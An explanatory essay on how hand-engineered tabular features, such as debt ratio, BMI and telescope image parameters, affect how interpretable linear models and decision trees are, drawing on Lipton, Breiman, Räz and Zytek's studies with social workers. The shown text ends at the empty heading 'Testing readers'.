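# Why hand-engineered tabular features make linear models and decision trees easier to interpret

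## Tables, simple models and what "interpretable" means

Tabular data is data in rows and columns. Each row describes one case, such as a loan applicant, a patient or a chemical compound. Each column, or feature, holds the value of one named input for every case. Another column holds the outcome the model has to predict, such as whether the applicant defaulted or how long the patient stayed in hospital. In most such tables, someone has chosen rules for turning the raw record, which is the data as first collected, into numbers. For example, a rule might turn years of bank transactions into the number of late payments in the past two years. A column defined by such a rule is a hand-engineered column, and the whole set of rules is the feature map.

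Researchers often call linear models and decision trees "interpretable" and contrast them with neural networks. Lipton (2016) points out in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* that the American credit-scoring company FICO uses logistic regression, a kind of linear model, and gives interpretability as a reason. The inputs include the average age of a person's accounts, the debt ratio and the number of late payments. A refused applicant can make sense of a score built from these inputs, partly because the model is simple and partly because somebody had already made the inputs meaningful.

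Three invented applicants will serve as an example:

| Applicant | Debt ratio | Late payments | Defaulted |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.20 | 0 | no |
| B | 0.65 | 4 | yes |
| C | 0.40 | 1 | no |

Debt ratio and late payments rise together here, so they are correlated. The usual measure, Pearson's correlation coefficient, is the covariance of two columns divided by the product of their standard deviations. It ranges from −1, when one column falls in a straight line as the other rises, to 1, when they rise together in a straight line. It measures only linear relationships, so if the values of x are spread evenly around zero, x and x² have a correlation of 0 even though x determines x². "Correlated columns" is a broader term for columns whose values carry overlapping information, whether or not the relationship is linear.

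### Linear models, trees and forests

A linear model multiplies each column by a number and adds up the results:

f(x) = b + Σ β_i x_i

Here x_i is the value in column i, β_i is that column's coefficient, and b is the output when every column is zero. Training means choosing b and the coefficients so that the predictions come close to the known outcomes.

For a yes-or-no outcome the sum cannot serve as a probability, since it may fall below 0 or exceed 1. Logistic regression solves this by using the sum to predict log-odds. If p is the probability of default, the odds are p/(1 − p) and the log-odds are ln(p/(1 − p)), which can take any value. Suppose training produced this model:

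log-odds of default = −3 + 2 × debt ratio + 0.5 × late payments

Applicant B gets −3 + 1.3 + 2 = 0.3, a probability of about 57%. Applicant A gets −2.6, or about 7%. One more late payment adds 0.5 to any applicant's log-odds, which multiplies the odds by about 1.65. On the probability scale, the same step takes A from 7% to 11% but B from 57% to 69%, so each late payment adds the same amount only in log-odds. Additive models replace each β_i x_i with a curve f_i(x_i), which a person can plot and inspect one column at a time.

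A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions about the columns. Does the applicant have more than two late payments? If so, is the debt ratio above 0.5? Each route through the questions ends in a leaf, and every case that reaches the same leaf gets the same prediction. The standard training procedure tries every column and every possible cut-off, keeps the question that best separates the outcomes, and repeats the search within each of the two resulting groups. It then prunes questions that add too little accuracy to justify their complexity.

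A random forest combines many trees, often hundreds. Each tree is trained on a random resample of the cases, and the column for each question is chosen from a small random subset. The forest averages the trees' predictions or, for categories, takes a vote. Breiman (2001), who developed the method, reported in *Statistical Modeling* that on one set of letter-recognition data a single tree misclassified 12.4% of test cases and a forest 3.4%. He graded single trees A+ for interpretability and B for prediction, and forests F for interpretability and A+ for prediction. Forests got the F because nobody can readily trace a vote among 100 trees. A forest therefore does not count as a simple model, even though each of its trees does.

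Error rates depend on the score cutoff used to predict default. AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, doesn't require a cutoff. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen defaulter gets a higher score than a randomly chosen non-defaulter, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is a perfect ordering. AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so a model can have an excellent AUC even if its predicted probabilities are all far too high.

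### Three kinds of transparency

Lipton complained that papers called models interpretable without settling what the word meant. He distinguished transparency, which means understanding how the model itself works, from explanations that people construct after the fact, such as a map of the pixels that most affect an image classifier's output. He divided transparency into three kinds.

A model is simulatable if a person can work through the whole model, from inputs and coefficients to prediction, in reasonable time. The credit formula above meets this standard easily, but a linear model with 5,000 columns doesn't. For this reason, Lipton denied that linear models or trees are interpretable by nature, since a compact neural network may be easier to follow than an enormous tree. The difficulty of simulating a tree also depends on whether we measure the whole tree or the path for a single case.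 A balanced tree with 1,024 leaves contains 1,023 questions, but each prediction requires answering only ten of them.

Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, put simulatability to a test with 1,000 people recruited online. Each participant received a decision tree, a logistic regression and a small neural network, worked out the answer for one input, and then judged what would happen if one value in the input changed slightly. Guessing would give 50%. Among the 930 participants who passed an attention check and said they had tried, the results were as follows:

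| Model | Correct on the original input | Correct on the changed input | Correct on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 77% | 77% | 64% |
| Logistic regression | 64% | 62% | 46% |
| Small neural network | 60% | 54% | 36% |

The tree clearly did best. Logistic regression did better than the network on the changed input, but on the original input the difference was too small to be reliable, possibly because participants filled in nearly identical worksheets for both. The models were also tiny, with at most five input columns, because the researchers dropped a planned ten-column data set after pilot participants took too long.

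The inputs in this experiment were synthetic numbers labelled a to e, not hand-engineered columns. The researchers chose them so that nobody's background knowledge could affect the result. People could still run the models, so simulatability, at least at this scale, does not depend on the columns meaning anything.

Decomposability requires that each input, parameter and calculation have a meaning of its own. Lipton's example is a tree node that picks out patients with a diastolic blood pressure over 150. *Interpretability in ML*, an overview, compares two small trees of the same size for recognising handwritten digits. One uses hand-made columns such as the number of corners, and its split between 4s and 7s makes sense because 4s tend to have more corners. The other uses the brightness of 784 individual pixels. A person can follow it just as quickly, but it is not clear why those pixels and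 cut-offs should matter. The pixel tree was much more accurate, though it still got only half the digits right.

Hand-engineering does not guarantee decomposability. Lipton's definition excludes models with "highly engineered or anonymous features", and he argued that linear models often need heavily engineered columns to match deep networks, which work on raw inputs that are at least intuitively meaningful. He seems right that linear models often need such columns. The pixel tree casts some doubt on his claim about raw inputs, because a useful column needs a meaning that bears on the outcome. A pixel's brightness is clearly defined but gives a person no reason to expect a 4 over a 7.

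Algorithmic transparency concerns the training procedure. For linear regression, mathematicians can prove that training reaches a single best solution, provided no column is an exact combination of the others. Neural networks have no comparable guarantee. Decision trees can be unstable. Breiman found that removing a random 2–3% of the training cases could produce a quite different tree with almost the same test error.

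Researchers still use this scheme. Billa (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, sorts models by all three kinds and caps the depth of decision trees to keep them simulatable. *Interpretable DNA Sequence Classification via Dynamic Feature Generation in Decision Trees* (2026) requires the first two: a biologist should be able to work through a prediction by hand, and each split should correspond to a specific sequence pattern. *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries* (2026) is more formal. Under its definition, a user can predict a model if, after translating its inputs and outputs into terms meaningful to them, they can build a mental model that gives matching answers. Column names supply much of that translation in a credit table, but nothing supplies it in the pixel tree.

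### Understanding a model and understanding the world with it

In *ML interpretability*, the philosopher Räz (2024) distinguishes understanding a model, which means knowing what function it computes from inputs to outputs, from using the model to understand something about the world that produced the data. Lipton's three kinds leave this distinction implicit. Räz deals only with understanding the model, and argues that people grasp linear models and trees in two different ways.

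People can understand a linear model from its formula, which is a sum. Each column contributes independently of the others, and its coefficient gives the size of that contribution per unit. Raising the debt ratio by 0.1, for example, changes every applicant's log-odds by the same amount, because the model is a flat surface over the columns, with the same slope everywhere.

A tree has no such property. Its questions cut the space of possible inputs into box-shaped regions, with one constant prediction in each:

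f(x) = Σ c_j · 1[x is in region R_j]

where c_j is the prediction for region R_j and the bracket equals 1 for the region containing x and 0 for the others. The prediction in one region gives no information about the region next door. A person has to start from the whole partition and then look up the values, and the drawing of the tree makes this possible because it describes every region by the short list of answers that leads there. The description stays short only while the tree is small. A tree that keeps growing can fit any finite data set perfectly, and by then there is nothing simple left to grasp. On the other hand, a small tree remains readable even in a table with hundreds of columns, since the columns it never splits on drop out. Räz adds that the same holds for a linear model with few non-zero coefficients.

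Being easy to read doesn't make a model true. Breiman argued that conclusions from a fitted model are about the model's mechanism, and may be wrong if the model imitates nature badly. He gave the example of choosing the best five columns out of 30 for a linear regression. Of the roughly 140,000 possible sets, many usually come within 1% of the lowest error. He wrote out three illustrative equations of this kind, in which only one column appears more than once. Each is easy to read, but a reader would draw different conclusions from each about which columns matter.

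Lipton describes a model for predicting deaths from pneumonia that assigned a lower risk to patients who also had asthma. That was a correct reading of the model, and the pattern in the data was real, but it arose because hospitals treated asthmatic patients more aggressively. A hospital that used the model to decide who could wait would have withdrawn the care that kept these patients alive. Lipton also notes that the association between vaccination and flu can be positive or negative, depending on whether the table includes columns for old age, infancy or immunodeficiency. Räz accepts that this sort of fragility is a real problem but classes it as a problem of understanding the world with a model. That seems right, because each fitted formula stays legible whichever sign the coefficient has.

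Being able to read a model's coefficients may not help people notice when the model is wrong. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh et al., 2018) reports experiments in which 3,800 people estimated New York apartment prices with the help of a linear regression. Everyone saw the same apartments and predictions, but only some saw the coefficients. The model used either two or eight familiar features, such as floor area and number of bathrooms. People who saw the coefficients of the two-feature model were best at anticipating its output. Yet in the first experiment, people who saw coefficients were less likely to correct the model when it overpriced unusual apartments that had more bathrooms than bedrooms. The difference essentially disappeared in a later experiment when a note pointed out that these apartments were unusual, which suggests that the extra detail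 had distracted people.

### The argument in three premises

The case for hand-engineered columns and simple models comes down to three claims:

1. The columns have meanings. A person who knows the field can say what each one measures and why it might bear on the outcome.
2. The model combines the columns simply, by adding them up or by asking a few questions about them.
3. Credit for a prediction can therefore go to things that people can name.

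The first two claims are independent. Only the second is true of the pixel tree, and only the first is true of a random forest trained on FICO's columns. Both are true of the credit formula, and each column's contribution seems easy to read off, with debt ratio adding 1.3 to applicant B's log-odds and late payments adding 2. But meaningful columns and a simple sum aren't enough to justify the "therefore" in the third claim. People with heavy debts also tend to pay late, so the two columns partly record the same information, and a model that weighted them quite differently might predict defaults almost as well.

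## How a hand-engineered column compresses raw data

The credit formula starts from two columns, but the lender starts from a much longer raw record. Write r for that record, φ for the feature map, and g for the model fitted to the resulting columns. The whole system is then

prediction = g(φ(r))

For applicant B, φ reduces perhaps several hundred bank transactions to a debt ratio of 0.65 and four late payments, and g turns these into log-odds of 0.3.

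A person who reads the coefficients learns about g but has to trust φ. The rule behind "late payments" might count a payment as late after one day or only after thirty, and it might include or ignore disputed bills. If the lender switched from one day to thirty and retrained the model, the coefficient would probably rise, because a payment a month overdue is a worse sign than one a few days late. Someone comparing the two formulas could not tell whether the borrowers or just the counting rule had changed.

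### Body mass index

Heaton (2017), in *An Empirical Analysis of Feature Engineering for Predictive Modeling*, gives body mass index (BMI) as an example of a column that analysts construct from other columns. BMI is weight in kilograms divided by the square of height in metres, and the World Health Organization (WHO) defines obesity in adults as a BMI of 30 or more. In terms of the two raw measurements, the border is a curve:

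weight = 30 × height²

| Height | Weight at which BMI reaches 30 |
|---|---|
| 1.50 m | 67.5 kg |
| 1.60 m | 76.8 kg |
| 1.70 m | 86.7 kg |
| 1.80 m | 97.2 kg |
| 1.90 m | 108.3 kg |
| 2.00 m | 120.0 kg |

A decision tree that uses height and weight can only approximate this curved border with a staircase, because its regions are boxes. Between heights of 1.50 m and 2.00 m, the border rises by 52.5 kg. If the tree divides people into height bands and gives each band its own weight cut-off, it needs 27 bands to stay within 1 kg of the border over that range. That takes 26 splits on height and 27 on weight. With BMI as a column, the tree needs only one split, on whether BMI is at least 30.

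A linear model handles the raw columns much better, because the curve is nearly straight over this range. The line weight = 105 × height − 90.9 stays within 1 kg of the curve from 1.50 m to 2.00 m. Outside that range the line fits less well, and at 1.20 m it puts the border about 8 kg too low.

Logarithms make the border exactly straight. Taking the logarithm of both sides gives

ln(weight) = 3.40 + 2 × ln(height)

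so a linear model with ln(weight) and ln(height) as its columns can represent the border at every height. The price is readability. Few people know their log-weight, and to interpret the 2 a reader has to reason that a person who is 1% taller can weigh about 2% more before reaching the border. Logarithms do nothing for the tree, because they leave everyone in the same order of height and the same order of weight. Any question about ln(height) is equivalent to a question about height, so the staircase has as many steps as before.

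The columns worth making by hand therefore depend on the model. Heaton tested this by generating data sets whose outcome was an engineered quantity, such as a ratio or a count, and checking whether models could learn to predict it from the raw inputs. A random forest of 100 trees succeeded on logarithms, powers and simple ratios. It failed to count how many of 50 yes-or-no inputs were "yes", because each split in a tree uses one input, so a tree would have to branch on a huge number of combinations. A neural network succeeded on the count but failed on the ratio. Heaton did little tuning, so these failures may not be limits of the methods. "Number of late payments" is the same kind of count. A linear model could compute it from monthly yes-or-no entries by giving each entry the same coefficient, but a small tree could not.

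### What compression discards

A person 1.60 m tall who weighs 76.8 kg and a person 1.80 m tall who weighs 97.2 kg both have a BMI of 30. Once φ has done its work, no model can tell them apart. Information theory describes this loss with mutual information, written I(Y; R), which measures how much knowing the raw record R reduces uncertainty about the outcome Y on average. For any feature map,

I(Y; φ(R)) ≤ I(Y; R)

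Anyone with the raw record can compute the columns from it, so the columns cannot contain any information about the outcome that the record lacks.

The two sides are equal when φ is sufficient for Y, meaning that once the columns are known, the rest of the record doesn't help predict Y. Sufficiency depends on the outcome. For example, BMI is sufficient for an adult's WHO weight category, which is defined by BMI alone, but not for the size of coat they need.

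WHO calls BMI a "surrogate marker of fatness" and notes that waist measurements can help with diagnosis. *Definition and diagnostic criteria of clinical obesity* (2025), by a commission of 58 experts, reports that BMI can both underestimate and overestimate body fat. It recommends that doctors confirm excess fat by measuring it directly or by adding a measure such as waist circumference, except in people with a BMI above 40. Most of this problem arises because a record of only height and weight has no direct information about waist size or muscle, so a model given both raw columns would also misjudge many muscular people. Changing φ can recover information that the formula discarded, but only if it was in the original record.

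The inequality leaves a puzzle: if hand-engineering can only lose information, why do simple models often predict better with engineered columns? Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, answer that mutual information assumes a predictor with unlimited computing power. An encrypted message contains as much information as the plain text, but a reader without the key can do nothing with it. They therefore define information relative to a family V of models that the predictor is allowed to use:

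I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

H_V(Y | X) is the lowest average penalty that any model in V can achieve when given X, and H_V(Y) is the lowest without X. The penalty for each case is −log of the probability the model assigned to the actual outcome. If V contains every possible model, I_V is ordinary mutual information. If V contains only linear regressions with a fixed error size, I_V is the outcome's variance multiplied by R², the share of that variance that the best regression explains.

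If a column x takes the values −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2 equally often and the outcome is Y = x², then x and Y have a correlation of 0, and a linear regression on x explains none of the variance in Y. A regression on x² explains all of it. The feature map φ(x) = x² discards the sign of x, which is irrelevant to Y, and makes the rest usable by a linear model. BMI similarly discards some of the information in height and weight and makes the rest usable by a decision tree with only one split. *Data Checklist* (2024), which applies this measure to testing data sets, states the general principle that a feature creates no new information and can only make existing information more usable.

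### A telescope recording reduced to 15 numbers

Gamma-ray astronomers have relied on hand-engineered columns since the 1980s and have written down both the rules and the physical reasons for them. A high-energy gamma ray that hits the atmosphere sets off a shower of secondary particles, which emit a flash of bluish Cherenkov light lasting a few nanoseconds. A telescope on the ground records the flash as a roughly elliptical patch. Cosmic rays, which are mostly protons, cause similar flashes, and the model is used mainly to tell the two apart. Even when a telescope points at one of the brightest gamma-ray sources, it records hundreds to thousands of cosmic rays for every gamma ray.

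Pagliaro and La Barbera (2026), in *Machine Learning for Event Reconstruction in Imaging Atmospheric Cherenkov Telescopes*, describe the standard feature map step by step. Software first converts each pixel's signal into an amount of light. It then cleans the image, keeping pixels above a high threshold along with any neighbours above a lower one, and discards the rest as night-sky glow or electronic noise. Finally it summarises what remains using a method that the physicist Michael Hillas proposed in 1985, based on the centre of the light and its spread in different directions. A random forest receives the resulting columns, which include these:

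| Column | Rule | Reason for using it |
|---|---|---|
| Size | Total light in the cleaned image | It tends to rise with the particle's energy |
| Width | Spread of the light across the ellipse | Gamma-ray showers are narrower than proton showers |
| Length | Spread of the light along the ellipse | It reflects how the shower developed on its way down |
| Concentration | Share of the light in the two brightest pixels | Gamma-ray images tend to be more compact |
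| Leakage | Share of the light in pixels at the camera's edge | It identifies images that the camera cut off |

Width has the clearest justification. A gamma ray produces a cascade of electrons, positrons and further gamma rays that stays close to its axis. A proton also produces pions and muons, some of which fly off at large angles and widen the shower. Results from random forests fit this account. Pagliaro and La Barbera removed one column at a time and retrained, using simulations of the ASTRI Mini-Array, a group of nine telescopes on Tenerife. Removing width lowered performance the most, cutting a single-telescope forest's score for separating gamma rays from background by about a quarter. *Observation of the Crab Nebula with the Single-Mirror Small-Size Telescope stereoscopic system* (2025) also ranks width as the most important column.

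Even a well-justified column can reflect several causes. *Generation of Imaging Air Cherenkov Telescope images using Diffusion Models* (2026) points out that a large size can come from either a high-energy particle or a shower that landed close to the telescope. Width depends partly on the camera. In data from the H.E.S.S. telescopes in Namibia, the distribution of widths has a dip at about 2 cm, which *Improvements to monoscopic analysis for imaging atmospheric Cherenkov telescopes* (2025) traces to images with only five to seven lit pixels. Each pixel is 5 cm across, so an image that small reveals little about the shower's true width.

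Jobst, Heckmann and colleagues (2026), in *The Analysis, not the Aperture*, measured what this compression costs. They simulated a small, idealised telescope that records each flash as a film of 128 frames, each with 60 × 60 pixels, or 460,800 numbers in all. The standard method reduced each film to 15 image parameters for a set of random forests. For comparison, they trained a transformer, a type of neural network, on the complete films. The table gives the AUC for separating gamma rays from protons at different energies, in teraelectronvolts (TeV):

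| Energy of the gamma ray | Forest on image parameters | Transformer on full film |
|---|---|---|
| 0.08–0.16 TeV | 0.71 | 0.83 |
| 0.16–0.32 TeV | 0.80 | 0.91 |
| 0.32–0.63 TeV | 0.89 | 0.97 |
| 0.63–1.26 TeV | 0.94 | 0.99 |

Low-energy showers are faint, and cleaning removes most of their light before their shape can be measured. Bright images lose much less. The forests estimated energy more accurately than the transformer wherever both methods worked. At 1 TeV, 68% of the forests' estimates fell within 18% of the true value, while the same share of the transformer's fell within 24%. Jobst and colleagues attribute this to the transformer having to learn three tasks at once while each forest specialised in one.

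These gaps are not a pure measure of what φ discards, because g changed as well. A better model can get more out of the same columns. Pagliaro and La Barbera report that combining three tree-based models raised the separation score from 5.94 to 6.74 with no new columns at all. (The score is the share of gamma rays kept, divided by the square root of the share of background kept. It depends heavily on the chosen cut-offs, so only scores from the same comparison can be set side by side.)

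A good part of the loss seems to happen when the images are cleaned, before the software computes any width or length. In *Deep Learning for Cherenkov Astronomy*, Grolleron, Plard and colleagues (2026) used about six hours of real observations of the Crab Nebula from a large telescope on La Palma, and gave the same type of neural network images with different amounts of cleaning. With strictly cleaned images, the network was more sensitive than the standard forest below 0.2 TeV and less sensitive above it. With lightly cleaned images, it was more sensitive than the forest at all energies up to 1 TeV, by as much as a factor of three at 0.08 TeV, and matched it at higher energies.

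The network did no better with uncleaned images than with strictly cleaned ones. Grolleron and colleagues attribute this to having to train it on simulations, which reproduce noisy pixels poorly. The result is consistent with the inequality, because the inequality compares the columns with the raw record under a single set of probabilities. Here, the network learned from simulated images and then classified real ones. When simulated and real images differ, discarding unreliable parts of the record can improve predictions even if those parts contain some relevant information.

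When hand-engineered columns leave out useful information, people can also add rules that compute new ones. For example, the basic shape parameters ignore when light reaches each pixel. This timing can help distinguish gamma-ray showers, which tend to sweep smoothly across the camera, from proton showers, which tend to move more erratically. According to Pagliaro and La Barbera, adding eight timing columns in simulations raised a forest's separation score from 3.32 to 3.68. The benefit was greatest below about 1.5 TeV, where sensitivity improved by up to 50%.

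### Has the complexity only moved?

Engineering a column moves complexity out of the model and into the column. The one-question BMI tree looks simple because the column already contains the curve, and the telescope's forest avoids pixels because other software has already processed them. In *Interpretable models for extrapolation in scientific machine learning*, Muckley, Saal and colleagues (2022) recommend moving complexity this way. For each split of their nine scientific data sets, they had a computer build 500,000 candidate columns by raising existing columns to various powers or taking their logarithms, then multiplying two to five of them together. They kept the candidate that correlated best with the outcome on held-out cases and fitted a linear regression to that column alone. The resulting g has only a slope and an intercept, and everything else is in φ. The regression's typical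 error was about twice that of forests and neural networks on familiar kinds of cases, but only about 5% higher on unfamiliar ones.

In the BMI example, the objection is only partly right. The tree on raw columns needed 53 questions to get within 1 kg of the border, while the combined system matches it exactly with one multiplication, one division and one question. The whole system is shorter to describe because the feature map can divide one column by another, which a tree cannot do. Other features may not shorten the description this way, and the telescope's cleaning and measuring software is much more complex than a single formula.

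People wrote the rules in φ, so other people can inspect them one by one. An astronomer can calculate the width of one image by hand, ask whether proton showers should look wider, and rely on the answer for every model that uses the column. The obesity commission likewise criticised BMI and proposed additional measurements without having to examine any particular prediction model. The quantities that a neural network computes between input and output have no such written definitions. The people affected by a model may still not understand its columns.

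This reply depends on the rules being available. If the lender has not recorded what counts as late, nobody can check the late-payments column, however clear its name. A name can also mislead. Two of the telescope's timing columns are labelled "RMS", for root mean square, a standard measure of spread, but Pagliaro and La Barbera warn that neither truly is one. The formula for the first omits the usual division by the number of pixels. The second takes a fourth root, which the original researchers chose because it separated the particles better. So if an image had four times as many pixels but the same spread of arrival times, the first column would double and the second would halve. A reader who relied on the names would think both columns measured the duration of the flash.

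Rules may also depend on one another. Size, width and length all come from the cleaned image, so changing a cleaning threshold changes all three, and a person who checks only the formula for width misses part of its definition. In Jobst and colleagues' version of the standard method, the thresholds are on record, but an automated search chose them because they scored well.

Automatic feature generation takes this further. Some of the formulas that Muckley and colleagues obtained are easy to make sense of. The one for the strength of concrete rises with the amount of cement and the age of the concrete, and falls with the amount of water. The formula for the weight of a fish is

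ln(width) × length₂² × √(height / length₃)

where length₂ and length₃ are two of the data set's length measurements. It has a squared correlation of 0.98 with weight, compared with 0.85 for the best original column. But the search did not require units to make sense, and the logarithm of a width in centimetres is not proportional to the logarithm of the same width in millimetres. The shape of the relationship therefore depends on which ruler somebody used. The formula for the band gap of certain crystals, which affects how they conduct electricity, includes the average number of one type of outer electron raised to the fourth power. It also includes the cube of a fraction with electronegativity in the denominator. Every ingredient has a name and anyone can compute the result, but the fourth power is there because it won a comparison among half a million candidates, and its squared correlation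 with the band gap is only 0.39.

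## When people can read a column

A person could compute the band-gap formula by hand and still not know why it should predict anything. The argument for simple models depends on the columns having meanings, and researchers seem to disagree about whether feature engineering makes columns more or less meaningful.

Lipton argues that heavy feature engineering makes a linear model less decomposable. He cited his own work on clinical records, in which linear models came close to the accuracy of recurrent neural networks (networks that process a sequence step by step) only when their features were heavily engineered. Zytek, Arnaldo and colleagues (2022), in *The Need for Interpretable Features*, argue that models are "only as interpretable as their features" and want people to put more work into engineering columns. They base this on five projects with professionals such as social workers, doctors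 and security analysts.

### Engineering for accuracy and engineering for meaning

The two views are compatible because people engineer columns for two different purposes. One is to help a model predict better, or to let it run at all, by taking logarithms, filling in missing values, or replacing a category with several yes-or-no columns (one-hot encoding). The other is to help a reader reason about the column, for example by grouping children into infants, toddlers and teenagers. Lipton complains about engineering for accuracy. Zytek and colleagues recommend engineering for meaning, and they agree with him that changes made to suit the model often make columns harder to read.

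In *Individual Explanations in Machine Learning Models*, Carrillo, Cantú and colleagues (2021) estimated household incomes to help governments decide who should receive social benefits. They found that columns such as logarithms and entropies improve a model's accuracy but are unsuitable for explaining it to people. (An entropy measures how evenly something is spread over several categories.) Social workers in Costa Rica who use their system instead see a chart that compares a household with poor households on housing, assets, occupations and sociodemographic characteristics.

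Some columns both simplify a model and are easy for people to understand. BMI, for example, reduces a tree to a single split, and doctors already know what it means. More elaborate columns don't always improve accuracy. The MIT CSAIL lecture *Interpretability in Data-Centric ML* compares two models of Californian house prices, one using automatically engineered columns and the other using the data set's original columns. The automatic columns made the model harder to read, but both models explain about 85% of the variance in prices.

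Restricting a model to columns that already seem relevant is a problem for people who want to learn something new about the world, because the model then cannot find patterns that nobody expected. Zytek and colleagues accept this limitation, and note that some of the lost patterns might have been valuable discoveries.

### What makes a column readable

Researchers often praise "interpretable features" without defining them. Zytek and colleagues reviewed 106 papers from leading conferences and journals since 2015 that used this phrase or a close equivalent. Only 30 gave even a brief definition or a way of measuring interpretability. Seven of these counted features as interpretable if people had selected or engineered them, or if they resembled features that people select. By that standard, the telescope's misleading "RMS" columns would count as interpretable. Only one paper measured the interpretability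 of features with users, by asking 35 people online to calculate feature values from a formula.

Zytek and colleagues propose replacing the single word with a list of properties. These are the main ones:

| Property | What it requires | Example | Counterexample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readable | The name uses words or codes that users know | Age | x12 |
| Understandable | The column refers to a real quantity that users can reason about | Age | log(humidity) |
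| Meaningful | Users have reason to think the column is related to the outcome | Horsepower, for a car's top speed | Missing birth dates, for a child's safety |
| Trackable | Users can connect each value to the raw data behind it | Average pulse, linked to the pulse recording | A filled-in value with no warning |
| Simulatable | Users know enough to recompute the value from the raw data | Distance to water, with its formula | "Test grade over time" |
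| Abstract concept | The column combines several others into an idea that users already have | Light level | Brightness at 9 a.m. |

Lipton used "simulatable" to describe a whole model, but here it describes a column. "Test grade over time" is not simulatable because it might mean the slope of a student's grades or the latest grade minus the average. Every simulatable column is also trackable, but most of the properties can occur separately. For example, the band-gap formula is simulatable but not understandable, while "late payments" is understandable but not simulatable if the lender never recorded what counts as late.

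Many of these properties also depend on the reader. The WHO's cut-off of 30 may be obvious to a doctor but obscure to a patient. Zytek and colleagues point out that developers usually want columns in the form the model uses, while people making decisions with the model usually want columns that match how they think about their work.

They illustrate several transformations with a data set about Roosevelt National Forest in Colorado. Each row describes a patch of land 30 metres square, and the task is to predict which type of forest grows there. The table shows one measurement, elevation, in four forms, along with a principal component:

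| Column | Patch 1 | Patch 2 | Patch 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elevation | 3,179 m | 3,123 m | 2,157 m |
| Standardized elevation | 0.784 | 0.584 | −2.87 |
| Equal-width elevation band | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Elevation zone | Subalpine | Subalpine | Foothills |
| First principal component | −1.965 | 2.278 | −0.851 |

Standardizing a column means subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. The three values imply a mean elevation of about 2,960 m and a standard deviation of about 280 m, and a reader cannot convert standardized values back to metres without those two numbers. Standardizing changes neither the order of the patches nor whether a relationship is linear, so a developer can easily avoid this problem by training the model on standardized values and showing users the original ones.

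The equal-width bands and the elevation zones both discard the exact height, but their borders are set differently. The medium band runs from 2,525 to 3,192 m because the software cut the whole range into equal parts. If Patch 1 were 14 m higher, it would move into another band for no ecological reason. The zones follow ecological divisions, so a reader who knows that different trees grow in the foothills and the subalpine zone can see why the zone column should help.

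A principal component is a weighted sum of the original columns, with weights chosen to capture as much of the variation in the data as possible. Patches 1 and 2 lie in the same wilderness area and differ by only 56 m in elevation, yet their values on the first component have opposite signs. A reader with all the weights could recompute the values but might still not know what the component measures. MIT CSAIL shows a decision tree on principal components that has the same problem as the pixel tree. A reader can easily follow its questions but can't tell from them why one block of houses costs more than another.

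Light level, a hand-made alternative, adds up how brightly the sun lights a patch at 9 a.m., noon and 3 p.m. on the summer solstice. It is easier to think about than three separate indices, but it hides whether a patch is brighter in the morning or the afternoon. Patches 1 and 2 both have a "high" light level, although patch 1 is brighter in the afternoon and patch 2 is brighter in the morning. Zytek and colleagues warn that a developer could exploit this kind of concealment. For example, if a model for predicting reoffending used race, the developer could hide the effect of race inside a broad column called "socioeconomic factors".

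### Social workers and a model with 461 columns

In *Sibyl*, Zytek, Liu and colleagues (2021) studied how professionals use such columns. They spent a year working with 19 social workers and supervisors in a Colorado county who decide which reports of suspected child abuse to investigate. These screeners discuss each case for five to ten minutes. The county was introducing a lasso regression, a linear model whose training sets many coefficients to zero. People had made its 461 columns by hand from information such as the child's age, earlier referrals and court cases. The model predicts how likely the authorities are to remove the child from home within two years, and screeners see this as a score from 1 to 20.

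In the first trial, the screeners saw only the score. They tended to ignore it when it conflicted with their own judgement, and one team wanted to know how the model had reached it. The researchers then built a display showing how much each column had raised or lowered the score. Thirteen screeners tried it with realistic but synthetic data and called it helpful in 92% of their case analyses. They never described a ranking of the columns by overall importance as helpful.

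The display also revealed problems with the columns. One screener saw that missing birth dates for two parents had lowered a child's risk score, and could not imagine how that would protect anyone. The column was understandable but not meaningful to the screener. The county may hold fuller records on families it has dealt with before, so a missing date would suggest that the family has little history with the agency. If so, the coefficient is sensible for prediction but reflects the county's record-keeping, and collecting the birth dates would not put any child in danger.

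Other problems came from the form of the columns. Screeners found statements such as "child has siblings: false" unnatural, so the researchers changed them to "child does not have siblings". The model also had a column for the child's age and separate yes-or-no columns for age groups such as "less than 1 year old". An age group could therefore contribute a lot to the score while age contributed nothing. On a screen for trying out changes, users could change a child's age without changing the age group. The researchers merged these columns for display and added their contributions together, which left the total unchanged.

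Looking back on this project, Zytek and colleagues concluded that most of the screeners' confusion and distrust came from the columns, not from the model or the type of explanation. This is good evidence that the usual test for interpretable features is too weak, since all of the columns would have passed it because people had chosen them and named them in ordinary language.

The study is weaker evidence that columns matter more than models. The researchers did not compare the lasso with a more complex model on the same columns, or with the same kind of model on better ones. They relied mostly on interviews and comments. In the formal study they sorted only 12 reasons for low trust, and several of these were about the score itself or facts the model lacked. The model was also far from simple in Lipton's sense, because nobody can work through hundreds of terms in a ten-minute meeting. Screeners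 complained about the number of factors, many of which had almost no weight, and the researchers cut the default display to ten. Still, the screeners showed almost no interest in how the model worked internally. They wanted information about the case in front of them, which they could get only through the columns.

### When the raw record is more useful

In some of the other projects, users preferred the raw data to the columns computed from it. One project aimed to detect computers infected with malicious software that generates a long list of domain names and tries them one after another. The attacker generates the same list and registers one of the names, so that infected computers eventually make contact. The model used columns such as the number of failed lookups and the randomness of the requested names. Zytek and colleagues found that the raw logs were more useful to security analysts.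 To decide whether an alarm was genuine, the analysts needed to see the names the computer had requested, which the columns did not include.

Six clinicians who worked with a model of complications after heart surgery were used to seeing a patient's vital signs over time, and they found an average pulse less useful than the recording itself. Satellite operators wanted to know which values were real measurements and which had been filled in by software.

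These cases lend some support to Lipton's view that raw inputs are at least intuitively meaningful. But the raw records were useful because these professionals already knew how to read them, and nobody can read the brightness of a single pixel in that way. The analysts also needed the model to identify which computers to look at. In practice, they had difficulty connecting each alarm to the relevant lines of the log, which is why Zytek and colleagues treat trackability as a separate property. A column can work well as a summary if its users can also trace it back to the underlying records.

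### Testing readers

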